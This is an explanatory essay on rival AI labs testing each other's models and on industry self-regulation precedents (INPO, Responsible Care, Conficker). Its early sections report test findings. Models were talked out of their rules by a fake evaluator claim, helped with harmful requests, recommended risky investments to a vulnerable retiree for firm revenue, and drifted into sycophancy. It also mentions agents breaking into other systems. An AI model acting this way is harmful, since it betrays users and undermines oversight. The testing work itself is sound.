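In another test, OpenAI told the models to act as a maths tutor and never give the answer outright, then tried to persuade them to break that rule. Far-fetched stories, such as a prize for tutor of the month, fooled none of the seven model versions. The most effective prompt, a calm request from someone claiming to be a fellow tutor evaluating the model's teaching, fooled six.

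Anthropic relied heavily on an automated auditor, a version of Claude that played the user in long simulated conversations. Another copy of Claude scored the transcripts, usually without being told which model had produced them. The misuse scores came from about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 longer ones. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with plainly harmful requests, including requests for drug recipes and advice on planning terrorist attacks, when their instructions encouraged it. A simple, direct request was usually enough to get this help.

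In a smaller case, a simulated financial firm wanted higher fees, and GPT-4.1 recommended risky investments for a 68-year-old retired widow who had said she was worried about volatility. It calculated that the firm's revenue from her account would rise from about 0.97% a year to between 2.6% and 3.2%.

The most worrying sycophancy developed gradually. A model would at first question a simulated user's delusional beliefs and suggest getting help, then become encouraging after the user ignored this advice for a few turns. Both companies also tested for deception, sabotage and evasion of oversight in artificial scenarios, and found some concerning behaviour in both companies' models.

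### What a competitor's tests can add

Testers have to invent the situations in which a model might misbehave, and there are far more of these than one team will think of. Bowman and colleagues gave this as a reason for comparing notes with other developers. For example, Anthropic's tests covered whistleblowing and strange spiritual talk in very long conversations. OpenAI described these areas as less conventional than the ones it prioritised itself.

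On more serious matters, OpenAI said that Anthropic's findings generally matched its existing research priorities. The exercise therefore seems to have confirmed more problems than it discovered. That confirmation is still useful because it came from a competitor, which has no commercial reason to understate the problems.

Testing a competitor's model can also expose faults in the test. The automatic grader OpenAI used for the disguised requests gave the Claude models slightly lower scores than o3 and o4-mini. When researchers read the transcripts, they concluded that most of the gap came from grading errors. In one case, a simulated landlord asked how to hide a wish to exclude families and disabled people. The grader passed Sonnet 4, which flatly refused, but failed Opus 4, which steered the landlord towards lawful criteria such as income and references.

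Such errors affected every model but were more common with Claude. A developer that tests only its own models could easily fit a grader to those models' style of refusal and never notice. The most useful thing OpenAI learned from the exercise may have been about its own tools rather than Anthropic's models.

### Why the results were hard to compare

Neither company knew how to get the best performance from the other's models. Anthropic ran most of its tests in a text-only set-up built for Claude, in which GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with software tools in about 6% of transcripts. In the most common error, the model wrote that it was using a tool and then stopped. The set-up also couldn't run o3-pro, then OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because that model needed a different API.

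OpenAI's models accept a "developer message", an extra layer of instructions that Claude lacked, and OpenAI's researchers left it out to make the comparison fairer. When they put it back in the tutor test, GPT-4.1's score rose above 0.75 and o3's above 0.98. Leaving it out had therefore made OpenAI's models look worse than they would have been in a well-built product.

Some tests also favoured the other company's model. To see whether users could talk a model out of its instructions, OpenAI replayed conversations that human testers had developed by attacking particular OpenAI models. The Claude models did better than o3, but attacks developed against one model are weak evidence of how well another resists attack. Finding Claude's own weak points would have required people to develop new attacks against Claude.

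Model rankings could differ even between tests run by the same company. When Anthropic used a second automated auditor, which ran 50 investigations of each model and tried many short conversations in each, o3 no longer did better than the Claude models at resisting misuse. Both companies warned against precise comparisons, and neither report was a sound basis for a customer to choose a model.

### No duty to repair

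All the models were already on the market, so the results came too late to delay their release. Neither company described an obligation to fix what the other found. OpenAI reported that GPT-5, which it launched in early August, had improved on sycophancy, false statements and misuse. Bowman and colleagues reported significant progress on misuse and moderate progress on sycophancy in Claude Opus 4.1. But both companies were already working on these problems, and neither showed that its competitor's findings had led to a particular fix.

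Publication put some pressure on both companies, since each knew that customers and journalists would read about its models' failures. Each also knew that its competitor's failures would appear on the same day, which probably made the criticism easier to accept. Each may also have criticized less harshly because the other was testing its models.

The companies differed about what should come next. OpenAI called it critical that AI developers continue to hold each other accountable, and found the tests fairly easy to run. Bowman and colleagues expected such close coordination to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing, because it took a lot of organising and required expertise in unfamiliar models. They thought publishing tests for anyone to use would often scale better.

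A published test takes less work to share, since its author writes it once and every developer can run it. However, developers can train a model to pass a test they have seen, so a competitor's private test is harder to prepare for, at least the first time it is used.

### The draft agreement of 2026

In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported a possible successor. According to a summary by the South Korean broadcaster SBS, the companies and their lawyers had worked early in the year to complete a legally binding agreement. Each would get API access to the other's commercial models to look for vulnerabilities and hidden risks, and would promise not to retain the other's data. A Chinese summary, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, added that the draft excluded unreleased models.

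Other outlets disagreed about what had happened to the draft:

- **Still under negotiation.** Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, wrote that the companies were negotiating and might still change the details. The Indian newspaper Mint also described current talks. Both cited The Information.
- **Abandoned.** Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, wrote that the companies had dropped the deal for unknown reasons. His source was a podcast's summary of the reporting.
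- **Possibly signed.** SBS reported that a person familiar with the talks was unsure whether the companies had completed the agreement before July, when unreleased OpenAI agents broke into other companies' systems. OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment.

According to the best-supported account, lawyers drafted terms early in 2026, and the outcome is unknown. Reports that talks are still under way probably misread the original report, whose headline was in the past tense and which placed the idea in "the recent past". The companies may well have abandoned the deal, but a second-hand podcast summary is weak evidence for that.

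In mid-September, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to Digi.no's *OpenAI samarbeider med Anthropic og Google om KI-sikkerhet*, which did not mention cross-testing. By early December, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appeared to have announced an agreement to test the other's models.

A binding contract could have improved on the 2025 exercise by protecting the tester's access. A company that sells API access to a competitor can normally stop selling it. In August 2026, OpenAI told SpaceX that it would stop supplying models to a coding tool SpaceX owned, because it wasn't confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. OpenAI reversed the decision in December after the two companies agreed on stronger protections for its models and their outputs, as reported in The Standard's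 *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*. That was a commercial dispute, but a safety tester would also want some assurance that it wouldn't lose access because of an embarrassing finding.

The promise not to retain data was presumably meant in part to prevent distillation. As Ehsan observed, a tester who can query a model already has the raw material for distilling it. But a strict rule would make the tests harder to check. Anthropic's 2025 findings were based on thousands of simulated conversations, and its researchers needed the transcripts to determine what a model had done. If the promise also applied to the company under test, that company might have had to delete the tester's prompts, which would make it harder to train a model to pass the tests.

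None of the reported terms required a company to repair a flaw or postpone a release. The draft would have given each company a firmer right to examine the other's models, without changing who decided what to do about the results.

### Testing before release

Tests are most useful while a developer can still easily act on the results. Before OpenAI released its o1 model in December 2024, the American and British AI safety institutes tested it and gave OpenAI their findings, according to NIST. OpenAI could still have added safeguards or delayed the release. Once a model is public, thousands of businesses may depend on it, and someone who wants to misuse it may already have found the flaw.

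The July 2026 intrusion is another reason to test models early. The agents responsible had not been released, so an agreement limited to commercial models would not have covered them. Even a review shortly before launch might have come too late, because a model can do damage while its developer is still training it or using it internally.

Competitors have good reasons to refuse each other access to unreleased models. Early access shows the tester what a model can do and roughly when it will go on sale, and gives the tester a chance to copy it before its developer has earned anything from it. An unfinished model also changes from week to week, so a finding may be out of date by the time the tester reports it. A competitor that asks for another month of testing may be worried about safety, or it may want to delay the release to help its own product launch.

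Testing by competitors also creates legal risk. Elon Musk, who favours it, said that if a company released a model after a competitor had raised the alarm, "the liability in that case would be enormous", as Ehsan reported. A written warning would therefore give the tester some coordinating authority, even without the power to stop the release. But the potential liability also gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep testers out. Ehsan, who was writing for investors, concluded that cross-testing almost certainly could not stay voluntary, because the first company to accept it would create a record that the others avoided.

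That may be too pessimistic. OpenAI and Anthropic accepted public criticism of their released models in 2025, and a court might ask why a company had refused a test that its competitors allowed. But nobody has yet shown that two leading developers will give each other a model before launch.

### Competitors or resident evaluators

In July 2026, Elon Musk proposed that leading AI companies hold a call every few weeks about safety and review one another's models before release, with the government stepping in only as a last resort, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*. In September, he suggested that his company xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four Chinese companies run their safety tests on each other's models, which he compared to having competitors grade your homework. His competitors had not agreed, according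 to La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos*.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had made a different proposal two days earlier, that each frontier developer admit a resident team of outside evaluators with the kind of access employees have. The team would check that the company followed its own safety measures, report on incidents and assess models during training, according to The Tribune's *Must slow the pace down* (2026). Anthropic committed to this without waiting for the others. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same, according to Das's *Experts doubtful if AI race can be slowed down* (2026).

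Musk's plan has the advantage of using people who build frontier models every day, along with existing tests and computers. He thought it could start quickly and that China would probably agree, according to Digi24's *Companiile americane și chineze de IA, față în față*. But the work would grow quickly as more companies joined. The 2025 exercise involved two sets of tests, one in each direction. If eight companies each tested the other seven, one round of releases would require 56 sets, and nine companies would require 72. Resident evaluators would need only eight or nine teams. Automated tests would reduce the labour, though OpenAI's grading errors show that people still have to read the transcripts.

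Resident evaluators can also see much more than any company would willingly show a competitor. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the assessment, the evaluators may examine source code, training data, monitoring systems and versions of a model saved during training, and talk to the engineers responsible. Apollo's access includes some unreleased models.

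The small number of evaluators is a weakness. In October, Anthropic gave employee-level access to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs welcomed the step but thought six people could not audit a frontier developer, according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expected them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and compared their work to a pilot. A competitor could probably assign more people for a few weeks, but this would take them away from work on its own models.

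Neither competitors nor resident evaluators are fully independent testers. A competitor gains if customers hear about another company's flaws, but it may go easy on a company that will soon test its models in return. Ehsan warned that two dominant developers could certify each other and raise barriers to smaller firms without making anyone much safer. Resident evaluators have no competing product, but they need the company's continued cooperation and someone to pay them.

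When the companies made their promises, nobody had settled who would pay the evaluators, according to a CNBC report in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). A developer that pays its own evaluators may choose lenient ones. A common fund could weaken that influence by hiring evaluators on behalf of all the developers, but these companies have mostly avoided pooled funding.

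Publication rights help to some extent. Anthropic's evaluators may publish without its editorial control, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i test sui suoi LLM a valutatori esterni*. But evaluators also need employees who feel free to talk to them. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, but other employees may still be more careful about what they tell evaluators.

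The two proposals could be combined by having competitors write the tests and a resident evaluator run them inside the company that built the model. Neither company's staff would then handle the other's model or see its private tests, which would remove much of the risk of copying. The evaluator would have to keep both companies' secrets and would need enough engineers to make a test built for one company's models work properly on another's.

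## Peer evaluation in nuclear power and self-regulation in chemicals

American nuclear utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. They have let visiting evaluators into their control rooms for more than four decades, though each utility still runs its own reactors. The US chemical industry started Responsible Care in 1989. Its members promised to follow common safety and environmental codes, but at first no outsiders checked whether they did. Scholars have used these two cases to argue that self-regulation fails without penalties, and the evidence supports part of that argument.

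### A common budget for inspectors

INPO is a contrast case among coordinating bodies because its members pool a great deal of money. Tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Institute Of Nuclear Power Operations* show 2024 revenue of $118.4 million, including $112.3 million in contributions, and expenses of $113.1 million. The nuclear industry supplies all of INPO's funding, so the contributions are in effect dues. INPO's revenue was about 40 times what the Frontier Model Forum reported for fiscal 2025, and its chief executive's pay of $7.6 million was two and a half times the Forum's entire revenue.

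These dues pay for the joint work, including evaluators, training and data systems, while each utility pays for its own staff and repairs. INPO's record is therefore evidence of what companies can do when they share the cost of inspectors, but weak evidence of what a body funded by small dues could do.

### How an evaluation runs

Between visits, INPO monitors plants remotely. It collects data on components, power output and the number of events, and a utility's head office can compare its reactors with the rest of the industry, as an INPO executive explained in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026). If the data or a peer review shows a large enough gap, INPO writes it up as an area for improvement.

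INPO keeps its evaluations confidential, but some from the 1980s are in the federal regulator's files because Austin (1988), the president of the Philadelphia Electric Company, forwarded a long letter from INPO with its attachments. The company ran Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant with two working reactors.

In December 1985, a team of INPO staff and peer evaluators, who normally come from other utilities, observed work at Peach Bottom and compared it with written performance objectives. Under each objective they recorded a finding and a recommendation. One finding was that managers spent too little time monitoring and coaching their staff, a problem INPO had also reported the year before. Four days before the exit meeting, where the team presents its results to senior management, INPO's president, Zack Pate, sent extracts to the utility's chief executive. He asked to discuss the overall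 rating privately after the meeting. The plant got a 5, the lowest category, labelled "marginal".

A low rating brought more visits. A small team returned in April 1986 to check progress, and INPO scheduled the next full evaluation early. A low rating also embarrassed executives in front of their peers. According to Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the best-known study of INPO, its president showed the plants' ratings to the chief executives at their annual meeting. A rating that 50 peers have seen is harder for an executive to ignore than a consultant's report. Those peers had reason to care, because an accident at one plant could turn the public against every plant, which is what Rees's title refers to.

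INPO cannot fine a utility or close a reactor, whereas FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory organisation, has disciplinary powers under securities law. INPO depends on others to impose penalties, including the insurer Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL). In 1984, NEIL required Philadelphia Electric, as a condition of cover, to have INPO send the insurer every evaluation report. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that insurers still consult INPO's standards when deciding whether to cover a reactor and at what price.

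The other is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors and can shut them down. A former NRC official told Camacho that the agency leaves some of its work to INPO, notably in training for operations and maintenance. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, called INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

### Peach Bottom

INPO and the NRC both put pressure on Philadelphia Electric for years. Pate's letter and the regulator's records give the sequence.

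| Date | INPO | NRC |
|---|---|---|
| December 1984 | Finds declining performance and weak accountability | |
| January 1986 | Gives the lowest rating, 5 | |
| June 1986 | | Fines the company $200,000 and writes to its chief executive |
| November 1986 | Raises the rating to 4 | Chairman meets the chief executive privately |
| March 1987 | | Orders the plant to shut down |
| September 1987 | Lowers the rating to 5 again | Chairman publicly rebukes the executives |
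| January 1988 | Writes to the company's board | |
| August 1988 | | Proposes a record fine of $1.25 million |

The shutdown followed a tip from six engineers whom the company had hired from General Electric in late 1986. The company had put one on each shift to make the operators more professional, and the operators resented them. When the engineers complained to management and nothing improved, they told the NRC that operators were sleeping in the control room. The NRC received the information on 24 March 1987 and ordered the shutdown a week later, according to its *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987).

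The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Plant Ordered Closed* reported that the sleeping had gone on for at least five months, so it began at about the time of INPO's October 1986 evaluation or earlier. INPO had warned repeatedly about poor supervision and operators' attitudes. But Pate's chronology mentions no report of sleeping operators before the shutdown, and INPO had just given the plant a slightly better rating. Operators know when an evaluation team is visiting, but the General Electric engineers were there every night.

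After the shutdown, INPO formed a panel of five industry advisers at the chief executive's request. The panel and INPO both concluded that the trouble began at head office, while the company blamed the plant. In September 1987 the chief operating officer told Pate that outside consultants had found the problems unique to Peach Bottom. The next day, the consulting firm's president told Pate that the problems stemmed from the corporate organisation, and that he had told the company so weeks before. At an exit meeting in October, the chief executive asked INPO's team why it was telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganised.

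In December the company refused to let INPO see the interviews from its internal investigation. Pate telephoned, argued that a safety organisation had a right to the facts, and got access for one INPO manager. The manager found about seven inches of paper and no written analysis. Interviewees described rubber-band fights, video games on control room computers and a time when everyone in the control room was asleep.

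Pate then wrote to a committee of the company's board. His letter of 11 January 1988 called the operators' conduct "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and held corporate management responsible. He wanted the company to bring in outside managers and hold the existing ones to account. He supplied copies for every director and asked the chief executive to pass the letter to NEIL, the utilities that co-owned the plant and the leaders of the NRC. The insurer, the co-owners and the regulator could all hurt Philadelphia Electric in ways that INPO could not.

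When Austin forwarded the letter to the NRC on 29 January, he wrote that it raised no new substantive issues. He resigned on 3 February. Three Mile Island Alert (2019), a campaign group, says he resigned after INPO published its report, and most of the pressure on him seems to have come from that report. The NRC allowed the plant to restart in April 1989. The shutdown had cost the company about $250 million (Los Angeles Times, *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*), far more than the record fine.

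The timing at Peach Bottom suggests that peer pressure needed the regulator's backing, although the case is often described as a victory for peer pressure. For 27 months before the shutdown, INPO's warnings produced improvement plans and new organisation charts but changed little in the control room. INPO's letter had force when the reactors were already closed and the company needed the NRC's permission to reopen them. However, this is the record of one bad plant. Where a private warning worked, the utility would have fixed the problem quietly and left little record of it.

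### What Responsible Care asked of its members

The chemical industry also acted after a disaster. In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the public blamed the whole industry. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. The industry's main trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted a self-regulation programme called Responsible Care and required every member to take part.

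Members accepted ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices, on subjects such as pollution, emergency planning and transport. The codes specified what companies had to organise, but not what results they had to achieve. For example, the pollution code required an ongoing reduction in waste but gave no figure. King and Lenox note that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices.

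Each company graded its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. No outsider had to check the report. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but never did. One of its directors described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

This design invites two problems that economists usually associate with insurance. *Adverse selection* occurs when poor performers are especially keen to join, because membership makes them look like everyone else. A dirty company benefits most from the reputation that clean companies have earned, and after an accident it can cite its membership as proof that it followed accepted practice. *Moral hazard* occurs when companies put in less effort after joining, because nobody can see what they do. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004)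 adds free riding as a third problem.

### Measuring the effect on pollution

US law makes factories report their emissions of listed toxic chemicals, so researchers could compare members of Responsible Care with non-members. King and Lenox combined these reports with employment data for 3,606 chemical facilities, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. Between 130 and 160 firms were members, but they were large and owned about a third of the facilities.

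Their measure takes some unpacking. First they weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each facility's emissions from its size, its branch of the industry and the year. The gap between actual and predicted emissions, in standardised units, was the facility's score, and a firm's score was the average over its facilities, weighted by size. Finally they estimated

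annual improvement in score = δ × membership + effects of size, visibility and other traits + error

If joining Responsible Care led firms to improve faster than staying out, δ should be positive. The estimate was −0.045 (standard error 0.014), so members improved more slowly than comparable non-members, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. It was modest compared with the standard deviation of year-to-year changes in a firm's score, which was about 0.4. When King and Lenox used only changes within each firm over time, the estimate was −0.070 (standard error 0.040), which is too imprecise to rule out zero.

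King and Lenox also found that, after 1990, the yearly rate of reduction in total emissions rose by about 11 percentage points for non-members and only about 2 for members. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so members were getting cleaner too. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have led non-members to improve more than members by drawing critics' attention to the companies outside it.

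The evidence of adverse selection is suggestive. In 1990, members polluted more than non-members of similar size in the same branches, but this mostly reflects who already belonged to the trade association, since every existing member had to adopt the programme. Firms that joined between 1991 and 1996 were also dirtier than those that stayed out, which is better evidence. But the firms that left were dirtier than outsiders too, and King and Lenox found no sign of clean companies fleeing. Members may also have looked dirtier simply because they reported their emissions more carefully.

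In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found this study hard to interpret. Its comparison within firms depended on the few that joined or left the programme. It also relied on factories' reports of changes in production, which were so unreliable that a plant whose output fell by 20% might enter 0.8, 8 or 80. Firms that expected trouble cutting pollution might also have joined to get help, which would make members look bad even if the programme helped them.

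To get round this last problem, the researchers used instrumental variables, which are factors that make a firm more likely to join but should not directly affect pollution at the plant under study. Suppose local politicians press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining the programme then requires less extra work from Dow, and its plant in Louisiana enters too. The New Jersey politicians did not directly affect Louisiana's emissions, so any change there should come from membership. The method fails if Dow's engineers apply what they learned in New Jersey to the Louisiana plant. The researchers' statistical checks detected no such problem, though they acknowledge that no test can prove an instrument valid.

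An early version of their paper covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. It estimated that the effect of membership on air pollution per employee was between a 2% cut and a 12% increase. The final version, published in 2013, covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms. It found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants outside the programme. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the difference equalled roughly four years of progress.

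The estimate changed so much between drafts that it is a weak basis for judging how much harm the programme did. Neither research team found, in any version, that belonging to the programme made members cut pollution faster.

### Accidents and outside audits

By contrast, membership appears to have reduced accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) covered 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 firms from 1988 to 2001. Using instrumental variables, it estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a fall of 69.3%. When members were matched with similar non-members, the figure was 0.66. The true effect could be large or fairly small, but both methods point to fewer accidents. At the time, the programme had neither mandatory outside audits nor real penalties.

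Self-interest probably explains much of the contrast. An explosion wrecks a company's own equipment and stops its production, so good advice on preventing one saves the company money, while cutting legal emissions mostly helps the neighbours.

The programme may also have protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), found that an accident at one chemical company harmed other companies more after a major industry crisis, and less once the industry had formed its self-regulatory body. Members would have valued this protection even if the air was no cleaner. As King and Lenox point out, a trade association, unlike a fishermen's union whose fish are gone, can protect its members by changing public perception without fixing the underlying problem.

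In 2002 the association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, announced that members would need certificates from independent auditors. The requirement took effect in 2005, with first audits due by the end of 2007 and renewal every three years. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) explains that auditors visit headquarters and plants to check that a company has a system for setting and reviewing goals, but don't require any particular level of emissions.

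The published version of that paper (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' plants with others before and after the change. It covered 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically significant effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made a similar comparison across 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents.

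These results do not rule out a small benefit. A voluntary code also had less to add by 2002, when government rules covered 75% of the programme's original activities, up from 13% in 1988. Still, the industry had introduced the outside checks that critics asked for, and members' plants did not measurably improve. The auditors checked paperwork and procedures, so a company with high emissions could pass as long as it managed them systematically.

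### Sanctions and the rival explanations

King and Lenox concluded that industry self-regulation may need explicit sanctions, administered by "informed outsiders" who can examine a company and have no stake in excusing it. They contrasted Responsible Care with INPO, which Rees considered highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. They described their research as a single case and listed other differences between the industries, any of which could explain the outcome.

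INPO's effect is hard to isolate because every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs, leaving no outsiders to compare with members. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger noted this difficulty for programmes that nearly all of a concentrated industry adopts at once. Camacho cites 1998 modelling at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that attributed fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power to INPO's work. But even *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), published by the industry's own NEI, attributes better performance jointly to INPO, the utilities, the NRC and a change in the NRC's approach to risk.

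Nuclear utilities fear that one accident could put them all out of business. The Price-Anderson Act reinforces this fear by requiring the owners of other reactors to contribute if one plant's accident exceeds its own insurance. The blogger Jack Devanney calls the arrangement a "suicide pact" and thinks it explains why utilities created INPO without a government order. Chemical companies had a similar fear after Bhopal, but most of what Responsible Care covered had little to do with disasters of that kind. The programme seems to have done better on accidents than on routine pollution, although both had the same codes and neither had penalties. This suggests that sanctions don't fully explain compliance, and that companies will follow a common standard without much enforcement when breaking it endangers their own business.

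In INPO's early years, most utilities were regulated monopolies with separate territories. A utility lost no customers by teaching another to run a reactor well, and regulators generally let it recover its costs from ratepayers. Chemical companies, by contrast, competed with each other. The lack of competition among utilities probably made INPO easier to found, but it can't be essential to INPO's survival, since many states opened electricity generation to competition from the late 1990s and every nuclear utility is still a member. Following INPO's advice also saves utilities money. INPO executive Jeff Place told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million.

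INPO had 27 members in 2007, according to the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, while Responsible Care had 160 at its peak in King and Lenox's data. Olson's argument about small groups therefore favours INPO, and shaming a chief executive also works much better in a group of 27 than in a group of 160.

**A strong regulator.** Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report that INPO twice chose to reveal its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown. At Peach Bottom, INPO's letter came after the shutdown, but INPO still depended on the regulator. This explanation is the closest to King and Lenox's own, because the sanctions behind INPO come largely from the regulator. The chemical industry also had a regulator, the Environmental Protection Agency, but it had no arrangement by which a bad report from the trade association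 would put a member's operating licence at risk.

The threat of action by the regulator fits the Peach Bottom record better than the other explanations, with insurance as a useful second threat. In the certification studies, inspection alone was a poor substitute for such threats, at least when inspectors judged a company's procedures instead of its results. INPO's members jointly paid for evaluators who watched people work, knew what good work looked like, and could get a bad report to someone with power over the plant.

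New companies are now testing the arrangement. Of nine firms in a US government pilot programme for advanced reactors, only one had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers by April 2026, Camacho reported. An adviser to one of the others, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit to INPO's framework without knowing how the NRC would oversee small reactors. Most of these firms have never built a reactor, so their absence is less alarming than that of a utility with 20 reactors would be. But they have little experience of the savings that keep older members loyal, and some may never believe that an accident at another company would harm them.

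The NRC plans fewer plant inspections, which Nieh has justified partly by citing the strength of the industry's own safety culture. If INPO gets much of its authority from the regulator behind it, weakening the regulator would also weaken INPO.

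## The Conficker Working Group: joint incident response by volunteers

The Conficker Working Group, which fought a computer worm in 2009, had no common budget and no staff, whereas INPO employs its own evaluators and spends more than $100 million a year. Security companies, internet registries, academic researchers and Microsoft formed the group in a few weeks, and none of them had legal power over the rest. They mostly kept the worm's author from controlling millions of infected computers, but they failed to remove the worm from those computers.

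The fullest account is The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a lessons-learned study that the consulting firm wrote in 2010 for the US Department of Homeland Security. The firm interviewed 15 members of the working group, and core members reviewed the draft and helped write the recommendations. The study is therefore well informed but close to the working group's view of itself.

### A new list of names every day

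Conficker appeared in November 2008 and spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched a month earlier, but many people had not installed the patch. Infected computers joined a botnet, a network of machines that an outsider controls remotely, and waited for instructions. Criminals typically use botnets to send spam, steal data or flood websites with traffic. Nobody knew what this one was for, which made its size more alarming. A year later, estimates ranged from five million to 13 million machines.

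The infected machines needed somewhere to look for instructions. Defenders could have quickly shut down a fixed address, so the author gave the worm a formula that turned each day's date into 250 domain names, most of them gibberish. The machines tried that day's names. The author could run the same formula in advance, register one of the names and leave instructions there.

Researchers from Microsoft and other organisations worked out the formula soon after each of the first two versions appeared, according to Microsoft's *The story of Conficker* (2009). Defenders could then compute the lists of domain names and take the names first. They pointed the names at "sinkholes", servers that recorded which machines connected to them. The worm's author still had the advantage, because he or she needed only one free name a day and the defenders had to take all 250.

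Controlling the domain names let the defenders monitor the botnet but not command it. Piscitello (2010), in *Conficker Summary and Review*, explained that infected machines rejected any code without the right cryptographic signature, which presumably only the worm's author could produce. The group therefore couldn't order the worm to delete itself.

### From a credit card to the registries

Support Intelligence, a small security firm, began by buying the domain names at its own expense. The writer Mark Bowden said in PBS's *book chronicles fight to save web from sophisticated computer worm* that Rick Wesson of the firm bought them with his credit card. The firm was registering 500 names a day, presumably 250 for each of the two versions then in circulation. At an assumed price of $5 a name, this would cost more than $900,000 a year. Another firm, FireEye, had used the same tactic against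 a botnet called Srizbi in late 2008. It stopped after about two weeks because the cost became too high, and the criminals regained control.

Support Intelligence, a small firm, was the first to pay for protection that benefited Microsoft and everyone who used Windows, whereas Olson expected the largest member of a group to pay for the smaller ones. On 28 January 2009, the firm asked ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the domain name system, for financial help. Microsoft, Symantec and a few others contributed money, but those involved knew the arrangement could not last.

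They solved the problem by going to the registries. A registry keeps the master list of names under one ending, such as .com, and can make a name unavailable without anyone buying it. ICANN's contracts required a fee for each registration, so Neustar, which ran .biz, asked ICANN to waive it. ICANN had never had such a request, but it agreed. Neustar, VeriSign and Afilias managed all five endings that the first version of Conficker used. At a meeting in Atlanta on 3 February, they volunteered to block the names.

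The second version of the worm added three more domain endings, including China's .cn. Members expected trouble getting China's help, but the Chinese authorities agreed soon after a local holiday and blocked the names. Microsoft announced the group on 12 February and offered $250,000 for information leading to the arrest of the worm's author. By then the members had registered every domain name on the worm's lists for the next ten days.

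### Fifty thousand names

The worm's author then changed the formula. Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 3* (2009) reported that a version discovered on 4 March would generate 50,000 domain names a day across 110 endings, starting on 1 April. (Microsoft called this version D, but most of the group called it C.) At the same assumed price of $5 each, buying one day's names would have cost $250,000, as much as Microsoft's reward.

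Blocking now depended on registries all over the world. SecurityWeek counted 103 country domains among the new domain endings and noted that their registries generally had no formal relationship with ICANN. ICANN's staff contacted them anyway, explained the threat and sent each registry a list of its own names to block. Some of the contact details on file were wrong. The vast majority of registries cooperated, but a few said that blocking the names would break domestic rules, others wanted a court order first, and one accused ICANN of threatening it.

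The registries probably agreed in part because ICANN's request was manageable. Spread evenly over 110 endings, 50,000 names a day is about 450 for each registry, and software could do most of the blocking. Checking for names that somebody already owned was harder. Southwest Airlines, for instance, owned an address that infected machines were going to contact on 13 March, and the traffic might have overwhelmed its website. A registry that refused would also have left criminals able to use names under its own country's ending, and few registries would have wanted to explain that afterwards.

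On 10 and 17 March, the volunteers preparing the lists failed to register names that the older versions were due to contact, and the author used the gaps to move more machines to the new version. The Rendon Group, whose report gives the number of missed names as two in one place and three in another, attributes the misses mostly to human error, including mistakes in generating the lists. Many of the people who should have double-checked the lists had full-time jobs elsewhere. In all, nearly a million machines moved to the new version, some of them before these mistakes.

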